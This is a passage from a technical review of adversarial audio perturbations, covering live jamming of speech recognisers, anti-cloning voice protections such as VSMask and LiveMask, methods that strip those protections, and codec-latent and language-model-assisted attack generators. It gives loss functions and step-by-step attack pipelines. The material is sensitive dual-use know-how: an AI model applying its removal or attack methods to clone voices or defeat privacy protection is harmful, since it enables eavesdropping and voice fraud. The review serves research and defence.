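The order of events matters more. In the denoiser test, and probably in the other one, the attacker network adapted to a defence that was already fixed. In a real room, the speaker plays the perturbation once, and the eavesdropper can then keep the recording and try one denoiser after another, or wait for a better recogniser. The 47.0% shows that a network can get past a denoiser it has adapted to, but gives little indication of how well a network would do against one chosen afterwards.

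### Which words get through

The most common words, such as "the", "our" and "they", were the hardest to disrupt, and longer words were generally easier to disrupt than short ones. "Remembered" became almost unrecognisable to DeepSpeech, while "held" and "often" were unaffected. Chiquier and colleagues point out that common words carry little information, so it matters less if an eavesdropper recognises them.

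They suggest that long words are easier to disrupt because they have more temporal structure to predict. A simpler possible explanation is that DeepSpeech writes letter by letter, and one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If each letter had an independent 80% chance of being transcribed correctly, a three-letter word would be correct 51% of the time and a ten-letter word only 11%, even if the attacker predicted nothing. Word length also confounds the result for common words, because many of them are short.

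The paper also reports that the attack increases the error rate in only 4 of 1,631 cases. "Increases" must be a mistake for "decreases", because otherwise the attack would almost never work.

An eavesdropper could also guess some of the damaged words. In one transcript "fantastic" became "fantasted", which a reader would easily understand. Word error rate counts this error the same as a missing word.

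### People and rooms

The perturbation affected human listeners much less than DeepSpeech. When Chiquier and colleagues asked people to transcribe speech with and without the perturbation, they made only 4% more errors with it. This could mean four percentage points or a 4% relative increase, but it is small either way. The test measured only comprehension, so listeners may still have found the sound annoying. Because people can still understand the speech, the method offers no protection from a person who listens to the recording.

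There is much less evidence from real rooms than from software. Chiquier and colleagues had a person speak in two different places while loudspeakers played the perturbation and a separate device recorded the mixture. They published transcripts of two sentences but no error rate. In both, white noise at twice the amplitude limit had little effect, while the perturbation garbled much of the text. The opening words were transcribed almost correctly, as expected from the 2.5-second gap. One transcript begins with "do you want to go" and ends with "rest remant" for "restaurant".

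Two sentences are enough to show that the effect can survive a loudspeaker, some echo and background noise, but too few to show how often it does or how much it weakens. Chiquier and colleagues did not train the network with echoes, which they considered unnecessary because strong reverberation already defeats speech recognisers. That argument doesn't apply to a room with mild echoes, where the recogniser still works but the echoes alter the perturbation before it reaches the microphone.

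The network is trained on clean speech, but its microphone would also pick up the perturbation it plays, as with Gong and colleagues' attack. A system could subtract a sound it has just played, though echoes would make this imperfect.

In the press release, Vondrick says that the system works without any knowledge of the microphone's location or the software behind it, which is more than these tests show. Chiquier and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they warn that they have not tested the full variety of recognisers, other languages or people with speech impediments, and that users may rely on the protection when it fails.

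### How loud should it be?

Most attackers want a perturbation that nobody notices, because they hope to deceive the people who hear it. Here the people in the room have chosen to play the sound, so it only has to be quiet enough for comfortable conversation. Chiquier and colleagues compare it to a quiet air conditioner. O'Reilly and colleagues criticise it as conspicuous noise, which is a more serious fault in their own setting, where the person at the other end of a call hears only the altered voice. According to Evarts, Chiquier hopes to eventually make the sound completely imperceptible.

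A speaker who wants privacy also has a reason to play the perturbation louder, since it has to carry as far as the voice. The error rate rose roughly linearly with the amplitude limit up to about 0.02 of the speech peak, but this relation did not hold above that. Raising the limit from 0.008 to 0.02 makes the perturbation 8 dB louder.

In a room, the ratio that matters is the one at the eavesdropper's microphone. If reflections are ignored, sound amplitude is inversely proportional to distance. If the loudspeaker is set to give a ratio of 0.008 at equal distances, but the microphone is one metre from the talker's mouth and three metres from the loudspeaker, the ratio at the microphone is only 0.0027. Restoring it to 0.008 would mean playing the perturbation at three times the amplitude, and anyone sitting near the loudspeaker would hear it at well above the intended level. Someone who doesn't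 know where the microphone is has to guess the correction.

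## Live perturbations as protection for speakers, and their removal, 2023–2025

Neural Voice Camouflage hides what people say. From 2023, researchers adapted the technique to protect the voice itself from voice cloners, programs that can now imitate someone from a few seconds of recorded speech. Some cloners read out any text in the copied voice, and others convert a recording of one person into another person's voice. Both kinds use a network called a speaker encoder to condense a sample of the voice being copied into a vector, much as a speaker-verification system does. A protective perturbation shifts that vector so that the cloner copies the wrong voice.

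### How protection differs from attack

The speaker now runs the network, so they can record clean samples of their own voice and train the network on them, which an attacker hearing a voice for the first time can't do.

Other requirements are stricter. Colleagues in a meeting have to understand the speech and put up with the added sound for an hour. One convincing clone may be enough for a fraud, and the opponent can try several cloners and keep the best result. As with Neural Voice Camouflage, the opponent can also keep the recording and work on it later. The protection therefore has to withstand repeated attempts, whereas an attack on a voice assistant has to succeed only once.

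### VSMask: predicting a different voice

*VSMask* uses a predictive network modelled on Chiquier and colleagues', with a new objective:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖² − λ·‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖² over θ

Here E is the cloner's speaker encoder, x is the protected speech, y is a sample from a chosen other speaker, and δ is the perturbation predicted by the network with weights θ. The first term pulls the encoder's output vector towards the other speaker's, and the second pushes it away from the real speaker's. Without the first term, clones became noisy but still sounded like the real speaker. The developers chose an other speaker of the opposite sex in each case.

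They set λ to 1, so the squared lengths of E(x + δ) cancel, and training only pushes the vector as far as possible in the direction from the real speaker to the target. The objective has no minimum at the target, so only the limit on the perturbation's size keeps the vector from overshooting.

The network takes in 1.25 seconds of speech and, after a 0.4-second delay, supplies perturbation 0.4 seconds at a time. A universal perturbation trained for the same speaker covers the first 1.65 seconds. One prediction takes about 13 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and converting between waveform and spectrogram takes another 200 milliseconds, so about half of the 0.4-second delay is spare. The limit on the perturbation's size is 15% looser below 1.6 kHz and 15% tighter between 1.6 and 4 kHz, where hearing is most sensitive.

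The system's online mode uses software to add the perturbation to a call or voice message without delaying the speech. The mode its developers call "offline" is for conversation in a room, where a loudspeaker plays the perturbation as the person talks.

The main test used 60 speakers and AdaIN-VC, a cloner the network had trained against. The table shows how often a speaker-verification system accepted the clones as the real person. The ranges cover the four combinations of male and female voices.

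| Added to the voice sample | Size limit | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 86.0–93.2% |
| Random noise | 0.15 | 81.5–89.0% |
| Universal perturbation, repeated | 0.12 | 8.6–12.5% |
| PGD, whole recording | 0.10 | 0% |
| VSMask | 0.10 | 0% |

PGD took about 20 times as long to run as the audio lasts. Chiquier and colleagues had not compared their network with a universal perturbation. Here the predicted perturbation does better than a universal one, even with a tighter size limit. The universal perturbation could probably have been stronger, though, because it was the opening 1.65-second sound repeated, and its developers had optimised it for short clips, not for repetition.

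The protection was weaker when the opponent used a different cloner from the one it was made for, and the verification system accepted up to 15.2% of those clones. The system also recognised speakers' own speech less often when it was protected (68.5% of the time, compared with 98.8% when unprotected), so someone using VSMask might fail their own bank's voice check.

Twenty-five volunteers listened to the results. They rated the noise acceptable or better in more than 90% of their answers, and negligible or inaudible in about 60%. In more than 75% of answers, they described clones of protected speech as definitely a different voice.

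In a quiet room, with speech at about 75 decibels and an eavesdropping phone a metre away, a 50-decibel perturbation reduced the acceptance of voice clones to zero. The test covered only one room, and the developers had to fit a filter to that room's echoes and would need to refit it for another room.

### Hiding the speaker from machines but not from people

Some speakers want to stop software from identifying them while still sounding like themselves. O'Reilly and colleagues give the example of a call with a therapist, who learns from the nuances of a patient's voice. A synthetic voice would defeat the purpose of the call.

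*V-Cloak* (Deng, Teng and colleagues, 2023) uses a network based on Wave-U-Net, as FAPG does. The network adjusts features of the speech at several frequency levels, and is trained to hide the speaker's identity while keeping the speech intelligible and natural. Its real-time factor is 0.011. *V-Cloak* perturbs speech that software has already buffered, so it doesn't suit a loudspeaker in a room. Deng, Teng and colleagues did not test it against voice cloning, and hiding from a speaker recogniser doesn't guarantee protection from a cloner.

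The filter that O'Reilly and colleagues built a year earlier strengthens or weakens frequencies already present in the voice, many times a second, and so avoids adding a hiss. Its total delay is 56 milliseconds, including 48 milliseconds of lookahead. In tests on a database of 1,251 speakers, the recogniser used to train the filter identified the right speaker 99% of the time on clean speech and 3% of the time on filtered speech. The accuracy of a recogniser not used in training fell from 96% to 35%.

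That second recogniser still had the right speaker among its ten closest matches 66% of the time, so an investigator willing to check ten candidates by ear would usually find the person. But the filter preserves the voice well, with a PESQ of 3.74 compared with 1.35 for a universal perturbation. Listeners also rated the filtered speech close to clean speech, although only seven of the 20 participants were left after the team excluded unreliable ones.

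### A fixed filter for one voice

*ClearMask* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LiveMask, the VSMask group's next live system, which no longer uses prediction. LiveMask prepares two fixed effects from 150 seconds of a user's speech. One silences 16 narrow frequency bands, chosen to change the cloner's input as much as possible. At the paper's settings, these bands total about 375 Hz of a 24,000 Hz range. The other effect is an artificial echo of 30 milliseconds, short enough for the ear to merge with the direct sound. The group optimised the echo against three cloners together so that it would not depend on the quirks of one.

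Applying the effects to live speech takes tens of milliseconds. Wang and colleagues then tested three cloners that LiveMask had not trained on:

| Clones accepted | YourTTS | DiffVC | AGAIN-VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 95.8% | 93.4% | 88.7% |
| VSMask | 29.2% | 34.0% | 14.2% |
| LiveMask | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% |

The comparison puts VSMask at a disadvantage because its design assumes the defender knows the cloner. But speakers rarely know it, so these figures are a better guide to real use than the 0% in VSMask's own main test.

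Other live protectors from 2025 must also be prepared for a particular speaker. *Enkidu* (2025) fits a universal perturbation to a user from a few samples and applies it to speech of any length. *SafeSpeech* (2025) needs an average of 14 seconds of preparation, compared with about 300 for VSMask. When a loudspeaker played SafeSpeech's perturbations at 50 decibels in a quiet room, none of three recent voice cloners could copy the speaker's voice effectively.

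Prediction may matter less here than for transcription. A speaker's voice changes much less than the words do from one half-second to the next, so an effect fitted to the voice can remain useful throughout a conversation. An eavesdropper also cannot undo LiveMask by subtracting one stored sound, because its fixed filter changes the waveform in a way that depends on the speech.

### How much of the speaker comes back?

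In October 2025, *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* measured how well an opponent can undo this kind of protection. It covers two methods that optimise a perturbation for each example, MI-FGSM and GRA, and one trained generator, SSED. MI-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign step while carrying over momentum from earlier steps, and GRA is a variant designed to transfer better. SSED outputs a noise signal and a mask that sets the noise's strength at each moment. All three perturb a recording to move its speaker vector away from the original.

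The study assumes three levels of knowledge:

- An ignorant remover knows nothing about the perturbations and uses general methods such as compression, added noise or ordinary denoising.
- A semi-informed remover can run the perturbation method, and trains on pairs of clean and perturbed recordings.
- A well-informed remover trains together with the generator. This is possible only for SSED, because the optimised methods have no network to train.

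The measure of identity is the equal error rate of a speaker-verification system, which is the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the real speaker. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for male voices, using the recogniser that the perturbations were made against and the most successful remover in each case. Results for female voices were similar.

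| | MI-FGSM | GRA | SSED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 1.21% | 1.21% | 1.21% |
| Perturbed speech | 56.74% | 32.09% | 18.62% |
| After an ignorant remover | 13.03% | – | 3.94% |
| After a semi-informed remover | 30.67% | 10.73% | 1.21% |
| After a well-informed remover | – | – | 1.21% |

An opponent who can produce training pairs recovers the speaker's identity completely from speech protected by SSED, but only partly from speech protected by optimised perturbations. Against MI-FGSM, adding noise worked better than the trained remover. The noise made the recording less like the original but disrupted the finely tuned perturbation, whereas the remover was trained to restore the waveform rather than the speaker's identity.

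The generator itself may not be the cause, because SSED gave weaker protection to begin with and the version in the table was trained alongside a remover, which encouraged it to produce removable perturbations. But the removability study also includes an SSED generator trained alone, and a separate remover still cut its error rate from 23.99% to 1.53%.

A second recogniser, which was not used to make any of the perturbations, gives a fairer comparison. On it, the independently trained SSED started with stronger protection than GRA (14.57% versus 8.43%) but ended with less (1.31% versus 3.23%). So the study shows that identity is easier to recover from a trained generator's perturbations, at least for this generator.

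The semi-informed remover took out much less of the perturbation when the generator had been trained independently. With the generator that had trained alongside a remover, it raised the SNR from 32.4 to 42.6 dB, removing about 90% of the perturbation's energy. With the independently trained generator, it raised the SNR only from 33.2 to 36.4 dB, removing about half of the energy. The SNR gain was the same for GRA and slightly larger for MI-FGSM. An opponent can evidently recover the voice's identity while leaving much of the perturbation in place.

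The difference probably arises because a single forward pass is a simpler rule to learn than a long series of gradient steps. The difference matters for any protector distributed as an app, because an opponent can install the app and feed it clean speech to produce as many training pairs as they like. Training a separate network for each user, as VSMask does, may make this harder, but none of these studies tested this.

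A predictive network has a further weakness if the opponent obtains the user's own copy. The opponent can subtract VSMask's known opening perturbation to recover 1.65 seconds of clean speech, use the network to compute the next piece of perturbation from that speech, subtract it, and repeat this to the end of the recording. This works because the causal constraint makes each piece depend only on speech the opponent has already recovered. Compression or room echoes would introduce errors, which could build up from piece to piece. VSMask's developers accept that someone with full knowledge might recover the original audio, but they did not test such an opponent.

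### Purifiers built to stop attacks

Much of the work on removing perturbations was meant to defend speech models. A purifier processes every recording before the victim model receives it. An early purifier for speech, the Defense-GAN of 2021, replaces the input with the closest sound that a generative network can produce. More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which add enough noise to mask the perturbation and then reconstruct plausible speech from the noisy recording.

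In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied such purifiers to protected voices. They used three protections, each optimised separately for every recording, and up to six voice cloners. The table gives the share of clones that one verification system accepted, averaged over the cloners.

| Protection | No purifier | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Fan and colleagues' purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
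| AntiFake | 15.2% | 15.9% | 40.1% | 66.0% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 31.7% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6% | 26.2% | 65.6% | 72.3% |

WaveGuard applies simple transformations, such as lowering and restoring the sampling rate, while AudioPure is a diffusion purifier. VSMask withstood an ordinary denoiser and four WaveGuard transformations, none of which made the clones more like the speaker. But WaveGuard also had almost no effect on AntiFake's protection, which AudioPure weakened considerably, so VSMask's result is little evidence of how well it would withstand a diffusion purifier.

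Existing purifiers were built for classification, which only requires recovering the right word or speaker label, and they blur details that a cloner needs. Purified voices of different people moved closer together in the cloners' vectors. Fan and colleagues added a second stage that uses the known words to restore some of this detail. Their purifier did better than the existing ones against every protection, and listeners found the resulting clones more like the real speakers.

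The protector can try to counter purification by including the purifier when optimising the perturbation. Fan and colleagues tried this with AttackVC and one cloner, using approximate gradients because exact ones were impractical. A second verification system still accepted more than 80% of the clones after purification. A stronger optimisation might do better, but the protector would also need to know which purifier the opponent would use.

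Inaudible perturbations can be easier to remove. *SceneGuard* (2025) notes that they tend to occupy high frequencies and quiet parts of the signal, which compression and noise reduction discard. It instead proposes adding audible background noise that suits the scene. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) keeps its perturbations within the limits of hearing and focuses on speed, generating them up to 45.3 times faster than earlier methods that rely on knowledge of the cloning model.

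Better purification helps speech systems under attack but harms speakers who rely on perturbations to prevent voice cloning. A bank can use a purifier to stop adversarial perturbations from fooling its voice login, and a fraudster can use the same purifier to clone a customer's voice from a protected recording. The bank can replace its purifier when a better one appears, but someone who published recordings protected with AntiFake in 2023 can't add stronger protection to copies that other people have already saved.

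## Computing cost against perturbation size, as measured up to 2026

Live voice protectors use trained networks because a search is too slow to keep up with speech. Either method works for an existing recording, so the choice depends on computation and perturbation quality. A network takes a lot of computation to train but very little to run. Its perturbations may be weaker or louder than those a search would find.

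### When training pays for itself

Suppose training takes T seconds of computing, a search takes s seconds per input, and the trained network takes g seconds. Training has paid for itself after

N = T / (s − g)

inputs. Chiquier and colleagues give all three numbers for Neural Voice Camouflage. Eight graphics cards ran for about 48 hours, which makes 384 GPU-hours, or 1.38 million seconds. For each two-second window of speech, PGD took 3.13 seconds and the network 0.014 seconds, a saving of about 3.1 seconds. Training therefore pays for itself after roughly 444,000 windows, or 246 hours of speech.

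This assumes that the training and the timing test ran on equally fast hardware. Chiquier and colleagues name the cards they trained on but not the machine they used for the timing test. If that machine was twice as fast as a training card, PGD would take twice as long on that card, and the break-even point would drop to 123 hours.

The break-even point also depends on how PGD would be used. A live attacker would have to rerun it for every half-second of perturbation, which lowers the break-even point to about 62 hours. Someone with many finished recordings could run PGD on many windows in parallel, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten recordings, which reduces the computing time per window and raises the break-even point.

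Counting passes through the victim model measures computation independently of hardware. Training sent 100 hours of speech through DeepSpeech four times, and ten-step PGD sends each recording through ten times, so training takes as many passes as running PGD on 40 hours of speech. The break-even estimate from clock time is six times higher, probably in part because each training step also runs the attacker network forwards and backwards, about 15 times for a ten-second recording. By the same count, FAPG breaks even after about 6,000 speaker clips, or three hours of speech.

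One person who talks for two hours a day would need four months to produce 246 hours of speech, while a thousand people sharing one app would need 15 minutes each. But the network is made for one victim model, and adapting it to a denoiser or a hardened recogniser requires more training.

Training has since come to take much less GPU time. In their 2026 study, Xie, Cullen and colleagues trained a network that, like Chiquier's, works from sound alone. They trained it on the same 100 hours of speech, also for four epochs, in about 1.4 GPU-hours instead of 384. A newer graphics card explains part of the difference, and the task was also smaller because their network perturbs only one three-second stretch of each recording. They compared the network with a 40-step PGD but didn't time the PGD, so the two can be compared only by number of passes. By that measure, the break-even point is 10 hours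 of speech.

### Two separate losses

A live network does worse than a search that has the whole recording, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. With each term standing for an attack's success at the same perturbation size,

search − live network = (search − full-hearing network) + (full-hearing network − live network)

The full-hearing network receives the speech it perturbs as input. The first bracket is the loss from replacing optimisation with a network, and the second is the loss from not having access to future speech.

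FAPG receives the whole clip, so comparing it with full searches shows how much success is lost by using a generator instead of a search. At an equal amplitude limit, FAPG succeeded about as often as the searches, so the loss was close to zero.

Perturbations under the same limit can still differ in size. The Carlini–Wagner search is designed to minimize its perturbation, so it may have stayed well below the limit. FAPG's perturbations seem to have reached it, since Xie, Li and colleagues report a level of −30 dB, which corresponds to a peak of 0.03 in speech that peaks at 1. They don't report sizes for the searches' perturbations. FAPG may therefore match the searches' success with a louder sound.

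The second loss can be very large. Late playback lowered the word error rate that PGD caused on DeepSpeech by about 80 points. When Chiquier and colleagues ran PGD directly on wav2vec 2.0, late playback lowered the rate from 94.5% to 44.4%. A network trained to account for future speech loses much less. Neural Voice Camouflage recovered about three quarters of what PGD lost on DeepSpeech. The remaining 21 points include both kinds of loss and the silent opening of each recording.

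Gong and colleagues' network reached less than half of its expert's success rate. Much of this shortfall probably comes from replacing the expert with a trained network rather than from lacking future audio, because access to the whole clip hardly improved the network's timing. The network learned by imitating an erratic expert, whereas FAPG trained on the victim model's response and lost almost no effectiveness.

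The cleanest way to separate the losses would be to train the same network twice at the same perturbation size, once with the speech it has to perturb and once with only the speech before it. Chiquier's, Gong's and Cullen's groups didn't do this.

The 2026 study by Xie, Cullen and colleagues shows that PGD is an unreliable ceiling from which to subtract a live attack's results. They held every attack to an SNR of 20 dB and let PGD use the whole recording. Their sound-only live network caused more errors than PGD in eight of the 12 combinations of listening time and delay, and a universal perturbation did so in three. Taken at face value, these results would imply that access to future audio weakens an attack.

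This PGD produced word error rates between 12% and 17%, so it must have stopped far short of the best perturbation, as PGD did with the denoiser on DeepSpeech. Chiquier and colleagues reported a word error rate of 94.5% for PGD on another version of wav2vec 2.0, with the perturbation covering the whole recording. If a three-second window covers a third of the words, an equally effective PGD would reach an error rate of about 33%.

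### An attack inside an audio codec

In June 2026, a new kind of generator appeared to beat the searches by a wide margin. The generator in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) alters the recording's representation inside a neural audio codec, a pair of networks built to compress sound, rather than adding a sound to the waveform.

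A codec's encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, called latents. A quantiser then replaces each vector with entries from a fixed list, which makes the file small, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform. Bhattacharya and colleagues use the Descript Audio Codec without its quantiser. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so the generator couldn't be trained through the quantiser.

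The encoder and decoder stay frozen, and only the generator G between them is trained. An attack has four steps:

1. The encoder E turns the recording x into latents, z = E(x).
2. The generator receives z plus a vector e that represents the target, and outputs a change to the latents: δ_z = clip(G(z + e) + α·z, −2, 2).
3. The change is added and the result clipped again: z′ = clip(z + δ_z, −5, 5).
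4. The decoder D turns the altered latents into sound, x′ = D(z′), which goes to the victim model.

Clipping sets any number below −2 to −2 and any number above 2 to 2. Training adjusts the factor α along with the generator's weights. The generator is a linear layer followed by four convolutional blocks and a final convolution whose weights start at zero, so that the perturbations grow gradually during training.

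To train it, Bhattacharya and colleagues also needed a path for gradients from the victim model back to the waveform. They wrote the usual preprocessing (Fourier transform, mel bands, logarithm) in a form that can be differentiated. The loss is

L = L_target + λ₁ · L_margin + λ₂ · ‖δ_z‖₂ / B

where B is the number of recordings in a training batch and the last term discourages large changes to the latents. The first two terms depend on the kind of victim.

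For a classifier, L_target is the cross-entropy for the chosen class t, as in FAPG. The margin term uses the classifier's raw scores s:

L_margin = max(0, highest s_i among the other classes − s_t + m)

It stays positive until the target leads by m, so training keeps pushing beyond the decision boundary, where Li and colleagues' five-block network stopped.

For speaker verification, the victim outputs an embedding v, and the target is a person's embedding instead of a class label:

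L_target = 1 − cos(v, v_target)

L_margin = max(0, cos(v, v_source) − cos(v, v_target) + m)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The first term pulls the altered voice towards the target, and the second requires it to be at least m closer to the target than to the real speaker.

Because the target is an embedding, one network could in principle imitate anyone whose voice the attacker has a sample of. The earlier generators were limited to the targets they were trained for. But Bhattacharya and colleagues don't say whether any of their target speakers were new to the generator.

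They argue that the latents are easier to attack because they are compressed and have fewer dimensions than the waveform. The latents are compressed only in length. The encoder turns every 320 samples into one vector, but each vector appears to hold 1,024 numbers, judging by the generator's listed layer widths. One second of speech would then be 51,200 numbers in latent form and 16,000 as a waveform. The real compression happens in the quantiser, which the attack skips. A better argument for attacking the latents is that the decoder has learned to produce natural sound, so a change to them is less likely to come out as hiss.

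### Results and re-tests

The attacked models were a transformer that recognises 35 spoken commands with 98.37% accuracy, two versions of a convolutional network that classify city noises and acoustic scenes such as streets or stations, and the speaker verifier ECAPA-TDNN. The verification tests used 251 speakers, and ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate on clean speech was 0.33%.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also rebuilt two earlier generators, FAPG and the one Wang, Dong and colleagues (2021) described in *Fast speech adversarial example generation for keyword spotting system with conditional GAN*. The second generator takes the target word as an extra input and trains against a discriminator, as AdvGAN does for images. It also trains against several keyword classifiers at once, so that its perturbations depend less on any one of them.

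The table gives the share of inputs that the victim assigned to the chosen target.

| Attack | Commands | City noises | Acoustic scenes | Speaker verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 12.63% | 30.21% | 77.27% | 12.43% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 50 steps | 66.22% | 92.21% | 96.65% | 82.64% |
| FAPG | 80.77% | 96.52% | 95.80% | 78.40% |
| Conditional GAN | 93.56% | 77.13% | 95.97% | – |
| Codec generator | 77.65% | 97.17% | 94.07% | 99.80% |

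The codec generator does much better than the two older generators on speaker verification, slightly better on city noises, and worse on commands. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that individual speech sounds in a one-second clip are hard to change through the latents. Most commands that missed the target word were still misrecognised. The victim recognised only 3.32% of the commands correctly, so it mistook about 19% for some other wrong word.

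In untargeted attacks, the codec generator had the highest success rate on all four tasks, with 96.58% on commands, 99.11% on city noises and 100% on the other two.

The re-tests show that the older methods also work when another group runs them. FAPG's targeted success rate on commands was 97.77% in its own paper and 80.77% in the re-test, which used a more accurate victim model with 35 words instead of ten. On city noises, its success rate rose from 92.93% to 96.52%. The conditional GAN was less reliable. It did best of all the methods on commands, but its training collapsed on speaker verification, so Bhattacharya and colleagues could not evaluate it on that task.

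The codec generator took between 3.5 and 6.7 milliseconds per input. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that it was up to 18,900 times as fast as a search and 24 times as fast as earlier generators. Both figures come from speaker verification, where FAPG, an earlier generator, took 80 milliseconds. On the other three tasks, FAPG took 5 to 15 milliseconds, and the codec generator was only 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast.

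Some of the timings are odd. FGSM takes only one gradient step, but it took 0.95 seconds on commands, while ten steps of PGD took 2.49. On speaker verification, FGSM took 0.08 seconds and PGD 1.98. The codec generator took less time on a ten-second acoustic scene than on a one-second command. The group used two kinds of graphics card and doesn't say which was used for each figure, or whether the times include the codec's encoder and decoder.

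The attack is fast enough in any case, since even 15 milliseconds is short compared with a one-second clip. But the generator takes complete recordings as input and its output replaces them, so the attack is real-time only in speed and wouldn't work through a loudspeaker in a room.

### Unequal limits

The comparison with the searches is weak because the attacks had different limits. PGD could change each sample of the waveform by at most 0.01, where 1 is full scale. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, that guarantees an SNR of at least 20 dB. The codec generator could change each latent number by up to 2, but nothing limited the decoded waveform, so how the change sounds depends on the decoder.

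The results include no SNR, no PESQ score and no listening test, so the size of the codec generator's perturbations is unknown.

The limit on perturbation size matters more here than it would for added noise, because the decoder can produce any voice and any word. With a loose limit, a generator could reach 99.80% on speaker verification by making the recording sound like the target speaker. A listener would then hear a different person, and the attack would amount to voice conversion. The generator could also turn "yes" into an audible "no", which the classifier would be right to report. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe their attack as stealthy, but their results can't rule out either possibility.

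Bhattacharya and colleagues also don't control for the effect of the codec itself. They give the victims' accuracy on clean recordings but not on recordings that have only been through the codec. Even with no change to the latents, the decoder's output differs slightly from the original recording, and the victim might make some errors on it. The effect is probably small for the speech and speaker models but could matter more for acoustic scenes, where the victim was wrong on 23% of clean recordings.

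#### A badly tuned search

PGD's settings were also poor, because its step size equalled its limit of 0.01. If it started from the clean clip and used the sign of the gradient, as the standard version does, each sample of the perturbation could only be −0.01, 0 or 0.01, so its ten steps would jump between extremes instead of closing in on a good perturbation. Chiquier and colleagues also ran ten steps, but each was 20% of the limit. The Carlini–Wagner search ran for 50 steps with a single value of the constant c, whereas the method's inventors had tuned c over 20 values.

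PGD's targeted success on spoken commands was 12.63% here and 96.03% in the FAPG paper. The FAPG paper used a small convolutional network, ten words instead of 35, and a limit of 0.03, which allows a perturbation almost 10 dB louder. Judging by its running time, PGD also ran for about 20 steps there. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and nobody has tested them separately, so the gap doesn't show that the newer victim resists PGD.

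The most direct test would be to run PGD on the latents, with the same clipping and decoder. If that search also reached nearly 100% on speaker verification, the high success rate would be due to the codec, and the generator would add only speed. Such a search is feasible, since a month earlier Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, had optimised perturbations one at a time in a codec's latent space so that they would survive audio compression.

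### What an equal comparison would report

A fair comparison would give each attack's success at several measured perturbation sizes. SNR is a reasonable starting measure for an added sound, but it can mislead for a codec, as it did for the altered music clips, because a decoder may shift the waveform slightly without any audible change. The comparison would also need a perceptual score and a listening test, with the codec's unaltered output as a second reference.

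The searches would run in the same space as the generator, with small steps, and continue until more steps stopped helping. The cost of training would appear next to the cost of each attack. The four studies that come nearest to this each leave something out:

| | Limit on size | Size reported | PGD steps | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAPG | Same amplitude limit for all | Peak ratio, for FAPG only | About 20 to 70 | 10,000 steps of 100 clips |
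| Neural Voice Camouflage | Same peak ratio for PGD and the network | None beyond the limit | 10, or 30 with a denoiser | 384 GPU-hours |
| Xie, Cullen and colleagues | Same SNR for all | SNR, within 0.15 dB of 20 dB | 40 | 1.4 GPU-hours for the sound-only network |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Waveform limit for PGD, latent limit for the generator | None | 10 | Not given |

Matching perturbation sizes is harder for live attacks because the attacker doesn't know how loud the next words will be. Xie, Cullen and colleagues scaled each perturbation to the exact energy of the speech it covered, which a live attacker couldn't do. They checked how much this helped by estimating the energy from the preceding three seconds instead. The SNR was then off by a median of 1.3 dB, and by more than 3.4 dB in one case out of ten.

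The break-even calculation should also compare attacks that work equally well. The 246-hour figure compares a network that produced a word error rate of 80.2% with a PGD attack that reached 100.9%. If PGD needed only five steps to reach 80.2%, it would take half as long, and the network would have to process about 495 hours of speech to break even. With the denoiser in place, the retrained network did better than thirty steps of PGD, so PGD would need more steps or a better search to match it before their computing times could be compared on equal results.

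## Adding a language model's forecast of the coming words, 2026

The 100 hours of audiobooks used to train Neural Voice Camouflage contain roughly a million words, far fewer than the trillions used to train large language models. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues published Semantic Gambit, a live attack that uses a large language model's knowledge of English. It transcribes the speech heard so far, continues the transcript with Llama 3 8B (a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters), and feeds the text to an attacker network along with the sound.

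Chiquier and colleagues had decided against forecasting speech because a sentence can continue in so many ways. Semantic Gambit uses its forecast only as an extra input to the network, alongside the sound. The network still learns which perturbation works best on average given both inputs, so a wrong forecast should weaken the attack less than it would if the attacker ran PGD on the predicted words.

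### What a live attacker may know

Xie and colleagues order attacks by how much of the recording the attacker knows. PGD uses the whole recording, a universal perturbation uses none of it, and a live attacker has only the past audio. They expect attacks to get stronger as the attacker knows more. They also point out that the causal constraint lets a live attacker compute anything from past audio, including a transcript and any forecast based on it.

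By the same reasoning, the forecast adds no information about the coming speech beyond what was already in the sound. In the earlier notation, the best live perturbation maximises E[L(x, δ) | h], where h is the speech heard so far. The forecast is computed from h, so adding it doesn't change the maximum, and a perfect network would gain nothing. The actual network has 7.3 million parameters and little training data, so it could well gain from Llama's knowledge of English, but any gain has to be measured.

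A second argument for text is weaker. Xie and colleagues note that the perturbation, once it starts, spoils what the attacker's microphone picks up but doesn't affect the transcript and forecast. However, it doesn't affect the sound recorded before it started either. To keep the attack going, the attacker would need to transcribe newer speech, which would be mixed with the attacker's own noise. Semantic Gambit avoids this problem by perturbing a single three-second window in each recording, whereas Neural Voice Camouflage plays continuously.

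### From transcript to perturbation

The attack runs in five steps:

1. The attacker listens for one to four seconds, and the victim model, wav2vec 2.0, transcribes what it hears.
2. Llama continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), the median number in three seconds of LibriSpeech.
3. Software spells out the transcript and the forecast letter by letter and marks which letters belong to which.
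4. The network combines the letters with MFCCs of the sound. Two self-attention layers let each letter and each sound frame draw on all the others. Further layers condense the result into 16 vectors and expand these into a three-second waveform.
5. A final step scales the waveform to an SNR of exactly 20 dB.

Training adjusts only the attacker network, to raise wav2vec 2.0's CTC loss on the correct transcript. It took 15.5 GPU-hours, about eleven times as many as the version without text.

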